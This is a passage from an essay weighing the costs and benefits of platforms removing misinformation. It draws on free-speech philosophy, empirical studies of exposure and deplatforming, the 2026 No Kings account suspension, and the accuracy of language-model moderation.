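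Misinformation does nearly all of its damage in those two ways. So in the threshold formula, Scanlon's principle changes M, the harm that removal would avert, more than it changes W. Because the principle excludes that harm from consideration, M falls to zero and the threshold rises to 1, however little anyone minds losing a post. That is hard to accept when the post promotes a fake cure that kills people. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon wrote that he had come to believe his theory was mistaken in important respects. According to Howard, Scanlon complicated the theory partly because he saw that listeners also have an interest in accurate information, which fraud undermines. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the 1972 paper to argue for wide tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

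Frederick Schauer's argument rests on distrust of governments, which are often self-interested or bad at regulating speech, and doesn't depend on an ideal of autonomy or truth. Howard gives the example of wartime bans on sedition, which governments used to suppress legitimate protest. On this view, the loss comes from letting somebody hold the power to remove posts, even if the removed post was worthless. W then depends on who does the removing and how easily outsiders can check their work. Howard points out that distrust alone can't explain why a perfectly trustworthy government should respect free speech, though people who hold this view deny that they need to.

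### A true claim, a sincere falsehood and a lie

Here are three example posts. In April 2020, a doctor writes that everybody should wear a mask, contrary to official advice. A patient writes that a herbal tea cured her cancer and will cure other people's, and she believes it. A stranger who knows the tea is useless copies her post word for word to see who falls for it.

If the platform has a rule against false cures, removing both the patient's post and the stranger's is correct under that rule, but the theories disagree about whether it is justified. The theory that separates the two posts most sharply comes from Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar. She holds that free speech protects the sincere sharing of thoughts, because people work out what they think, and cooperate with one another, by telling each other what is on their minds.

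| | Doctor's true claim | Patient's sincere falsehood | Stranger's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Very large loss, because readers keep their mistake | Some loss, because readers don't learn why it is false | Much the same as for the patient |
| Meiklejohn | Large loss, because it bears on public policy | Small loss | Small loss |
| Scanlon (1972) | Large loss | Large loss, because readers may judge for themselves | Much the same as for the patient |
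| Schauer | Depends on who removes it | Depends on who removes it | Depends on who removes it |
| Shiffrin | Large loss | Large loss, because she means it | Little or no loss |

All of these theories can give grounds for condemning the removal of the doctor's post, but in April 2020 a moderator could not easily have distinguished it from the many unorthodox medical claims that were wrong. Someone who agrees with Mill should therefore want a higher threshold for removing unusual claims than familiar ones, because a wrongful removal does more harm when few other people are making the same point. Software trained on official advice will tend to apply a lower threshold to unusual claims.

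The patient and the stranger posted the same text. Mill and the early Scanlon would treat their cases almost alike, because both philosophers care chiefly about what readers lose. Shiffrin cares about the speaker's sincerity, so on her view the patient has a strong claim and the stranger has hardly any. She also argues that political speech is not special, because a person's thoughts about politics are no more central to them than their thoughts about death or their friends. That is a good reason not to give a woman's post about her cancer less weight than a political post.

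In his 2021 book *Liars*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that false statements should stay protected unless they threaten serious harm that no less restrictive response could prevent, and that a deliberate lie deserves less protection than an honest mistake. His approach would make it easier to justify removing the stranger's post than the patient's, even though the tea is equally useless in both.

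But officials and companies have to decide which falsehoods qualify. Mill thought that people often suppress facts and misstate their opponents' views in good faith, so we can rarely be confident in calling it a moral offence. Moderators are in an even worse position, since they may see only the words, and here both posts use the same words. If they remove both, they silence the patient, but if they act only on proven lies, they will miss most lies. They can also be wrong about what is false, as the mask advice shows. Shiffrin herself opposes banning all lies, for reasons of tolerance.

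That reply is strong against a general power to punish lying, but weaker against narrow rules. As Howard notes, hardly anybody objects to restrictions on falsely calling someone a child abuser, or on labelling a drug safe when it can kill. Courts already decide such cases, but they do so one at a time and after hearing both sides, which a platform that removes hundreds of thousands of posts a day can't do. So it seems reasonable to accept Sunstein's test for serious harms while doubting that anybody can apply its distinction between liars and honest people to so many posts.

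### Is a post a trump or a weight?

The theories also differ on whether a large enough benefit to other people can justify a wrongful removal. Douek calls the approach that dominated the early internet "posts-as-trumps". It borrowed from American constitutional law, in which judges categorize one piece of speech at a time. A post outside the forbidden categories stays up, whatever anyone might gain from its removal. The phrase echoes Dworkin's description of rights as trumps over ordinary considerations of public benefit.

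Douek argues that the large platforms have since moved to proportionality, under which they weigh speech against other interests and need stronger reasons to restrict it more. In 2018 Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, admitted that its early rules had "likely over-rotated on one value". Facebook, which had once emphasised connecting people, announced in 2019 that it would limit expression for the sake of authenticity, safety, privacy or dignity. Douek compares the old job of sorting speech into categories to a taxonomist's, and the new job of weighing competing interests to a grocer's. She thinks platforms doing the new job owe the public a much fuller account of their reasoning, because nobody can check how they weighed those interests by looking up the right category.

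A trump is different from a very heavy weight. Suppose a false rumour about an actor's divorce mildly misleads ten million people, and removing it would also silence one person who had the story right. If that person's speech is worth as much as five million mild deceptions, the platform should remove the rumour. If it is a trump, the platform shouldn't add up the mild deceptions at all. A trump can still be overridden, but in Howard's account of Dworkin this requires a compelling justification, and a danger to life might provide one.

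Scanlon's later work offers a position between the two. He held that people weigh the interests at stake and then define rights by the result, but never balance the rights themselves. The weighing compares one person's reasons with another's, so trivial benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious loss. This rules out the usual way of filling in the threshold formula, where W and M are totals across many people. A platform could still remove a fake cure, since one person's reason not to be poisoned is stronger than another's reason to recommend the cure on that site. The view is harder to apply when a falsehood exposes each of a million readers to a tiny risk, because none of them has much of a complaint in advance, yet somebody will probably get hurt.

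Even people who accept weighing harms against each other can give more weight to harm to some people than to others. Howard distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to the person a restriction targets, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to everybody else. Liars who had a duty not to spread a false cure can fairly bear some of the harm involved in stopping it. The sewing volunteer breached no such duty, so the platform harmed her as a bystander and needs a stronger justification for that than for removing the lie. Like the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, this gives a reason to set W above M.

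### When the speaker can post elsewhere

Most of these theories began as arguments about governments. Unlike a government, a platform can't imprison anybody, and a user it removes can open an account somewhere else. Howard describes a dominant view in public debate that platforms are private and may host whatever they like, much as the New York Times chooses which opinion articles to print. Harris, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote in a 2024 paper on removing misinformation that free-speech objections have "somewhat less force" against private platforms than against states.

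Less is lost when a platform removes a post than when a state bans it, but how much less depends on the theory of free speech. Scanlon's 1972 argument is weakened the most, because it is about what a legitimate state may do to its citizens, and leaving Instagram is easier than leaving a country. Mill's argument applies better to platforms. He denied that the public had any right to silence opinion, "either by themselves or by their government", and he feared social intolerance as well as the law. He also thought that a truth needs advocates whom people listen to. A doctor whose warning about masks is removed may still be free to post it on a blog with twelve readers, but most of the people who need the warning won't see it.

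Speakers whose posts are wrongly removed lose only part of what they value about speaking. Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher whom Howard cites, separates the interest in declaring one's views from the interest in discussing them with others. A personal website is enough for declaring them, but discussion needs people who answer, and they may all have stayed on the old platform. The sewing volunteer is an extreme case, since her Facebook group was useful only because the other volunteers and the nurses were in it.

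For Meiklejohn, a removal does little harm if citizens hear the same point elsewhere, so the size of the platform matters a great deal. Schauer's kind of distrust is still relevant to companies because, although they have less power to abuse, governments can act through them. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, recounts that in October 2025 the US Department of Justice asked Meta to shut down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents around Chicago, and Meta did. A government can get a removal this way without first defending it in court.

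### Chilling effects and suspicion

Some of the loss doesn't show up in counts of removed posts, because people never write the posts. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when a rule aimed at harmful speech also deters harmless speech. Schauer traced it to rules that are vague or too broad, and to officials who apply them wrongly. Users who have seen a platform remove a friend's accurate post about vaccine side effects may decide not to post about their own. Howard notes that a chilling effect doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the rule. Schauer's remedy was to forbid only some of the harmful speech, leaving a buffer around legitimate speech. On a platform, that means setting the removal threshold somewhat higher than W and M would give if they covered only the posts people actually write.

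Deterrence also has a benefit. Harris expects that banning people who spread misinformation will discourage others from posting it. But the same fear also discourages legitimate posts, and a platform that sees fewer posts on a subject can't easily tell which kind it has deterred.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had read the community's guidelines, or who received an explanation, were more likely to see the removal as fair and to consider posting again. The posts were removed under many kinds of community rules, and people who did break a rule may also resent losing a post, so the survey can't show how many removals were wrong. But it suggests that part of the harm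 comes from not explaining removals, and a platform can explain them without leaving up any more misinformation.

Removal may also affect users who never lose a post. Harris argues that users who know moderators control which evidence they see may become suspicious of what remains, and with good reason, since that evidence is weaker. This is close to Mill's point about refutation. Harris also expects that removing only some false posts could make the remaining ones seem more credible, citing an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labelling only some false stories had that effect on the unlabelled ones. So removal could lead some users to trust accurate posts too little and others to trust the remaining falsehoods too much. Harris offers this as a reason for care, but grants that removing a widely shared fake may help people trust the popular posts that remain.

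### The suspension of No Kings

On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events, and reappeared at 3:03 p.m. Its administrators could not get back in until 5:41 p.m.

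Nobody has shown that this was a misinformation removal, and Meta gave other reasons for it. The company first said the account had been posting, sharing or commenting unusually often. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta said that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that its security system had mistaken this for a bot. Meta apologised for the error. The case is still relevant because a misinformation filter could silence the same account on the same afternoon, with the same loss.

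That loss barely affects an error count. By Meta's own figures, Instagram was making about 176,000 mistaken removals a day in the third quarter of 2025, so one more changes the daily total by less than a thousandth of one percent. Yet the suspension took away what Legum calls the organisation's biggest megaphone when it was most useful. Meta could restore the account, but a reminder to join an afternoon event is of very little use that evening.

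If Meta's second explanation is true, the company wasn't trying to control what anybody believed, so philosophers who judge censorship by the censor's purpose would find less to condemn. Meiklejohn's followers would care more about the voters who missed the information. Someone who shares Schauer's distrust would object that outsiders can't verify the explanation, particularly after the first one changed overnight. The coalition asked Meta whether it had been in contact with the Trump administration about the protests. Legum asked as well, and Meta did not answer that question. None of this shows a political motive, but it does show how quickly people suspect censorship when a mistake is unexplained. Within ten days, Oregon's attorney general and 13 others had asked for answers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity*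 (2026).

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026), a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, warned that wrongly removing political speech before an election can create an "irreversible chill" on participation. They asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a Meta programme that can require human review before the company acts against important civic groups.

Faster review is the other possible safeguard. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that President Lula's campaign in Brazil had accused Meta of restricting his accounts before the October 2026 runoff. Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A two-hour limit would not have helped No Kings, whose account was visible again after about 90 minutes.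 The coalition wanted a one-hour limit, which might have restored the account half an hour sooner on a busy afternoon.

A large audience raises both the harm of wrongly removing a post (W) and the harm of leaving misinformation up (M). A false statement about where to vote, posted by a big account on election day, reaches more people and leaves less time for a correction. If W and M both become ten times as large, the threshold W / (W + M) does not change, so higher stakes alone don't justify a higher threshold for prominent speakers or for the days around an election. But a correct decision becomes ten times as valuable, which is a good argument for having a person review the case before the account is suspended.

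## What is gained when misinformation is removed?

A post recommending the herbal tea can hurt a cancer patient only if she sees it, believes it and acts on it, perhaps by giving up chemotherapy. Removing the post helps her only if it interrupts that sequence. Researchers know far more about what people see than about what they do afterwards, so M, the harm that a correct removal averts, is much harder to estimate than the number of correct removals.

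### From a post to a harm

One way to write M is as a product:

M = V × b × a × h

Here V is the number of people the removal keeps from seeing the claim, b is the share of them who would have believed it, a is the share of those believers who would have acted on it, and h is the average harm when someone acts on it.

Suppose that removing the tea post keeps it from 10,000 people, that 1% of them would have believed it, and that 1% of the believers would have given up treatment. The removal keeps one patient in treatment. If the post would have reached only 40 more people, the platform would have to remove 250 posts like it to do the same. A platform that removed 249 of these obscure posts but missed the one that would have reached 10,000 people would have caught 99.6% of the false posts but prevented only about half of the harm.

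The formula leaves out harm that doesn't depend on persuading anyone new. For example, a rumour can bring together people who already believe it. Campbell (2026), who argues that social media companies have a duty to remove misinformation, counts damage to democratic institutions and the information environment as well as harm to people's well-being. Those harms may be large, but they are even harder to quantify.

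### How much misinformation people see

Sceptics' strongest argument concerns the first step, exposure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, cites an estimate that fake news makes up about 0.15% of the average American's media diet. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* tracked two groups of Twitter users, each of which posted more than eight million tweets with links. In both groups, about 0.47% of those tweets linked to a website that the ratings company NewsGuard scored as unreliable.

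In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) examined data on all active adult users in the United States, about 231 million accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. They called a source "untrustworthy" if Meta's outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught it posting falsehoods. Content from these sources made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

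About 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5% (nearly six million accounts), these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. A platform could therefore truthfully say that its typical user rarely sees misinformation, even though millions of its users see a great deal.

The measure also leaves out misinformation that the fact-checkers didn't catch. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that a source counted as trustworthy until the fact-checkers had caught it twice. The fact-checkers published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, although software applied verdicts like these to about 180 million pieces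 of content that year.

### A headline with 55 million views

The best evidence that fact-checkers can miss the most harmful content comes from a May 2024 paper in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They asked how much vaccine content on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19, which depends on how persuasive each item was and how many people saw it.

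The researchers measured persuasion in randomised experiments, showing people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asking whether they intended to get vaccinated. The experiments had 18,725 participants in total (Allen, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, 2025). The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024). The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

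CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did* reports that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for content flagged by fact-checkers, a 46-fold difference. Flagged falsehoods lowered intentions more per view than unflagged misleading stories did, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. The most-viewed link, a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

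Across about 233 million users, 0.05 points is roughly 117,000 people who no longer intended to get vaccinated, and 2.28 points is more than five million. These figures are predictions based on what people said in a survey about their intentions after reading a headline, so the number who actually went without a vaccine could be much smaller. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans could have been vaccinated if nobody on Facebook had seen the unflagged sceptical content.

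Facebook was already demoting and removing vaccine falsehoods, which may be one reason so few people saw them. Their small audience therefore doesn't mean that acting against flagged posts is pointless.

The larger gain would be much harder to achieve through removal. The doctor had died, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain, although most people probably read only the headline. Removing the story under a rule against false claims would be a mistake. A rule against misleading claims might cover it, but many people would think removal unjustified because the public has a legitimate interest in possible side effects. Rand's advice was aimed partly at journalists, who should ask whether a headline is likely to mislead readers as well as whether it is false.

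### Does removal change what people believe?

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also tested removal directly. Nearly 16,000 users agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers hid posts from untrustworthy sources in half of these users' feeds, which cut exposure to such posts by roughly 70%. They measured ten outcomes on each platform, including whether users believed false claims, how well they could tell true claims from false ones, how polarised they were and how far they trusted the media. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, even among people who had previously seen the most content from these sources, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

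This is the strongest evidence that removal can succeed at the first step and achieve little at the second. But the change was small, about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The feeds were also already cleaner than usual, because Meta had introduced 63 emergency election measures for all users. By one estimate, these had reduced untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

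With about 8,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would also usually miss a shift of one percentage point in the share who believe a claim, even though 1% of Facebook's American accounts is 2.3 million. An effect of 0.05 points, like the one Allen and her co-authors estimated for flagged vaccine links, would be far too small to detect. The two findings are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that removing known offenders has at most a small effect on the average user, though many people could still be affected in total.

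Which falsehoods a platform removes may matter more than how many. In a 2026 working paper, Madeline Jalbert and Morgan Wack found that removing plausible falsehoods reduced belief in conspiracies, whereas removing implausible ones did not. This fits the formula, because if hardly anybody would believe a post, b is close to zero and so is M. The study's participants nevertheless preferred to remove the implausible posts, according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026).

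Plausible falsehoods also make the trade-off worse, because they are easier to confuse with truths. When Wack and colleagues had an AI model check 2,250 posts about vaccines, the model was slightly less confident about the posts that people had rated harder to check. A platform that removes only obvious nonsense can report high precision while preventing very little harm. To prevent more, it would have to act on posts that tend to have a lower p, the probability that a post is misinformation.

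People often don't act on false beliefs, even when they hold them sincerely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New Study Explains When Some Conspiracy Beliefs Can Lead to Action* describes three studies with more than 6,000 American participants. Conspiracy beliefs were most likely to shape behaviour when people were certain of them, thought them important and saw them as useful for deciding what to do. A false claim that chemotherapy is poison gives a believer something to act on, unlike a false claim that the moon landing was staged.

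### After the platforms removed vaccine content

Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation in late 2020. Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, collected about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups and compared activity after the removals began with a projection of earlier trends. The number of posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages, 63% in anti-vaccine groups and 26% on pro-vaccine pages. If removals caused the drop on pro-vaccine pages, Facebook was silencing a good deal of the speech it wanted to protect.

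People's interest in anti-vaccine posts did not fall when the supply did. Likes, comments and other engagement on anti-vaccine pages dropped at first but repeatedly returned to the earlier trend during 2021, and engagement in anti-vaccine groups ended up averaging 52% above that trend. Page administrators linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one could find another. A much larger share of the remaining posts alleged severe side effects or deaths from the vaccines. Some of that increase was due to the news, since such posts also became more common on pro-vaccine pages.

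The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because Facebook introduced its policy just as the vaccines arrived. Projections from earlier trends can't show how much people would have argued about vaccines without the policy. Engagement might have been even higher if Facebook had removed nothing.

Twitter's record looks no better. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from 6.7 million accounts. After Twitter began its removals, the best-known American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets. But other sceptical communities grew more active, and by the end of 2022 the sceptics' combined share had risen from about 25% to about 60%. Their tweets also spread further, from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. The researchers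 don't claim that the policy caused these changes. Another possible explanation is that vaccinated people lost interest in the subject while the sceptics didn't.

Banning prominent individuals seems to work better. *How can we combat online misinformation* (2022), a review of earlier research, describes an analysis of 49 million tweets from before and after Twitter banned the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and two other provocateurs. Many of the ideas associated with them became less popular after the bans. Some followers move to other sites, but the review cites evidence that the new audiences shrink and don't make up for the lost viewers. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) likewise reports a drop in attention across the internet, which is a better test than a drop on the banning site alone.

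The review also cites research with the opposite result, and *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) suggests that groups built around conspiracy theories recover unusually well. One earlier analysis found that misinformation on Twitter declined when the site removed 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Broniatowski and Zhong's team found less activity among the targeted accounts but more retweets per follower, and links to lower-quality sites, both among those accounts and among accounts with similar politics.

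These results fit together reasonably well if removal mostly affects people who were not looking for the content. Someone who came across Alex Jones in a feed probably won't follow him to an obscure site, but a committed member of an anti-vaccine group will follow a link to the next group and is also more likely to believe what is there. Removal may therefore reduce V most among people for whom b is already low.

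### The sceptics and their critics

The Cato Institute argues that the problem is exaggerated because people are warier of what they read online than alarmed commentators suppose, and often share false stories to mock them. Surveys may also inflate the number of believers. In one review of 180 surveys on misinformation, more than 90% gave respondents no clear way to say they didn't know, so some of the recorded beliefs were probably guesses.

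It also objects that the category is too vague. If misinformation includes anything misleading, nearly every opinion article counts, because it leaves something out. One of its examples of a disputable claim is a post in which someone writes that a man died 48 hours after getting the vaccine and asks whether that was a coincidence. This is almost the same story as the headline with 54.9 million views. The objection is therefore strongest for the type of content that may have done the most harm.

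*What's the Harm*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, sets two conditions for any new law against conspiracy theories. Officials must be able to identify the theories with few errors, and researchers must show that the theories cause dangerous behaviour. The essay concludes that neither is possible, partly because people who act on a theory were often already inclined to act that way.

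The usual reply is that averages can hide harm. Exposure is concentrated among heavy consumers, and a falsehood can matter more in an emergency, when people must decide quickly. Misinformation might also do more damage where there are few reliable sources to contradict it. This last possibility is plausible but largely untested, because most of the evidence described here comes from the United States.

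It is also hard to predict who is vulnerable. Anspach and Carlson (2024), in *Not Who You Think*, randomly assigned people to a factual or a misleading social media feed. People with low information literacy were more often wrong even without seeing the misleading feed. But the feed increased false beliefs most among older people, people who distrusted mainstream media and, surprisingly, people with high information literacy. Someone who is already misinformed has fewer accurate beliefs for another false post to change, so removal might do more for people who are otherwise well informed.

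I think the sceptics are right about the average post and the average user, but their evidence gives little reason to leave up a fake cure that thousands of cancer patients are about to read.

### Do platforms have a duty to remove it?

Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that platforms have a moral duty to moderate wrongful speech. The simplest of his several grounds is that anyone who can protect others from harm without an unreasonable burden should do so. This duty depends on M, because removing the post protects nobody if everyone who would have read about the tea there will read about it somewhere else.

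Howard's second ground is complicity. A platform that gives people a space where they will foreseeably wrong others shares responsibility for those wrongs, and it has an especially strict duty not to amplify them. This ground doesn't depend on M in the same way. A shopkeeper who lets a swindler use the back room is complicit even if the swindler could easily rent another room. So evidence that banned users move to other sites weakens the first argument much more than the second.

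However, complicity requires that someone has done wrong, and a patient who sincerely recommends the tea may not be wronging anybody. Howard adds a duty not to amplify innocuous speech that becomes wrongfully harmful only when amplified. This duty could apply to the headline about the doctor, but it would be a reason to stop recommending the story, not to delete it.

Some of the people whom misinformation puts at risk never see it. A child whose parents replace her chemotherapy with tea because of a false post can't protect herself by being sceptical. Nor could the staff of a Washington pizza shop when an armed man arrived because he believed online rumours of child trafficking there. Mill's remedy of answering bad arguments with better ones helps these people only if the people who believe the misinformation listen. Those at risk have a stronger claim to protection than an adult who reads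 a bad argument and accepts it.

The gunman was responsible for his actions, and the law could deal with him. That answer is less satisfying in the child's case, because the parents meant well. But people also depend on what others learn from true posts. A patient whose neighbours never saw an accurate warning about masks had the same kind of claim against whoever removed it. Howard holds that the charge of private censorship can be answered, but a duty to protect people when the burden is reasonable still leaves open how much of that burden may fall on innocent users.

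### When the benefit is uncertain

Removing a post is a definite loss to the person who posted it, while the benefit is often a guess. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) give a theoretical reason why a moderator might remove it anyway. The moderator can't control how readers will respond to what they see, and classic results imply that only removing information changes the outcome robustly. Readers can ignore a warning label, but they can't act on a message they never see, whether it is misinformation or a correct warning.

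Uncertainty about the benefit lowers M but does not necessarily make it negligible. Suppose a wrongful removal does one unit of harm and a correct removal averts four, which gives a threshold of 0.2. If only one correct removal in ten averts those four units and the rest avert nothing, the expected value of M falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 0.71. But if that one removal averts 100 units, because the post would have killed somebody, M is 10 and the threshold is about 0.09.

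Requiring proof of harm before any removal in effect treats M as zero until someone supplies the proof. This is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, because it accepts the risk of leaving dangerous posts up in order to avoid removing harmless ones. The requirement is easier to defend for a criminal law than for a platform rule, because criminal penalties are heavier.

A larger audience leaves the threshold unchanged only if W and M grow in proportion. Readers' losses from a wrongful removal grow with the audience, as M does, but the speaker's own loss may not. Call the speaker's loss s, the loss to each reader w, and the harm averted per reader m. The threshold is then

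(s + wV) / (s + wV + mV)

If s is 1, w is 0.001 and m is 0.004, the threshold is about 0.73 for a post that would reach 100 more people and about 0.22 for one that would reach 10,000. With these values, a platform should be much surer before removing an obscure post than a popular one. Someone who follows Mill in caring mainly about what readers lose would set s close to zero, which would make the threshold about 0.2 for both posts.

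## Can better detection or milder measures end the dispute?

People would have little reason to argue about thresholds if moderation software rarely made mistakes, or if its mistakes did users little harm. Platforms are working toward both. Meta spent much of 2026 handing moderation to large language models, which can apply a written rule to a post. Platforms also already label or demote some posts that they could have removed.

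### What a better classifier changes

Suppose the platform with a million posts buys software that makes half as many mistakes of each kind. The strict setting now misses 2,000 misinformation posts instead of 4,000, and wrongly removes 495 acceptable posts instead of 990. The lenient setting misses 500 and wrongly removes 4,950. Everyone should welcome the improvement, whatever their values.

But people who disagreed about the two settings will still disagree. Moving from strict to lenient now catches 1,500 more pieces of misinformation and wrongly removes 4,455 more acceptable posts. As before, the move is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is less than about a third as bad as a miss.

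Some people who wanted no removals would accept them with the better software. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss preferred removing nothing with the old software. That person would now prefer the strict setting, because by their count it does 6,455 units of harm, against 10,000 for removing nothing.

Language models need a threshold too. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads the policy and the post and estimates the probability of a violation. Someone has to choose a target, such as a level of precision, a share of violations to catch or a limit on the harm from errors, and the model's operators then set a threshold to meet it.

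The wording of a model's instructions also affects how many posts it flags. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that more detailed rules made every model flag fewer randomly chosen posts, which brought the models closer to human annotators. So whoever writes the instructions can change how much a platform removes without adjusting the threshold.

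Better detection can't fix a bad rule. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company's Community Standards will stay the same and only enforcement will change. With perfect software in May 2020, Facebook could have found every tailor advertising cloth masks in breach of its ban. Sloppy enforcement sometimes spares people from an unjustified rule, and better software removes that protection.

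### Meta's switch to language models

In late 2025 Meta reported that language models had outperformed its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. The following March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use such models across its apps over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its current methods.

In early results, the models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no team had caught before. None of these published results concerned misinformation, which is often harder to judge from the post alone. One model recognised a fake sporting goods shop by its suspicious web address and unusually low prices, but a false claim about a vaccine may contain no such clues.

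By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites. Meta was aiming for at least 90% automation in some categories by the end of the year. It told the newspaper that the models caught 10% more violations than human reviewers and made 13% fewer errors. Those figures don't show how many of the avoided errors were wrongful removals.

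Meta's regular statistics hint that it has used the improvement more to catch violations than to spare innocent posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Facebook's overall precision had hardly changed since the previous autumn. But spam dominates the precision figure, so it could hide a real improvement for other kinds of content.

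*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by Meta's Oversight Board, lists several benefits of using LLMs: fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations for users, detection on a scale that neither reviewers nor older software can match, less disturbing work for reviewers, and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists drawbacks: bias, hallucinations (things the model makes up), doubt about whether such systems will protect human rights in a crisis, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

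The Board's co-chairs had already asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). The Board has had confidential early access to the system. In October 2026 the Board was still asking the public how appeals should work and when a case should go to a person, although the models had been handling half of the review requests since June.

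### How well language models judge claims

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested ten language models on misinformation. It collected 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages, from X posts that had received a community note (a correction written by users), and tested the models on the most recent claims. The score, out of 100, weights performance on true and false claims equally.

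The best model, xAI's Grok 4.3, scored 54 when it answered immediately, 72 when it reasoned first and 84 when it could also search the web. Reasoning without searching made several other models worse. Newer models will probably score higher, but no model can look up evidence that nobody has published yet. A platform may most need an answer before that evidence exists, such as during an outbreak or an attack.

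Even with web search, Grok's scores ranged from 77 on French claims about finance to 92 on Japanese ones. Those claims differed, so some may have been harder. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by testing eight openly available models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Every model did best in English. Given a random true claim and a random false one, a small Llama model rated the true one more likely to be true about 86% of the time in English but only 52% of the time in Arabic, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

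This gap may be easier to close than it looks. Ahmad and colleagues found that a model's internal activity often separated true claims from false ones even when its answers didn't. Adjusting that activity mathematically closed three quarters of the gap on average, without retraining. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, eleven models answered 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly in English and 94% in Chinese. But Chinese speakers write a great deal online. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested older models on claims in 30 languages and found significant weaknesses in under-represented ones.

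Meta states that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language and still handle it badly. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". A moderator relying on that translation would be judging the comment by words its author didn't write.

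The threshold also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Qazi (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages and found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least accurate models were often the most confident. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a platform that sets its threshold at 90% will wrongly remove far more posts than it intended.

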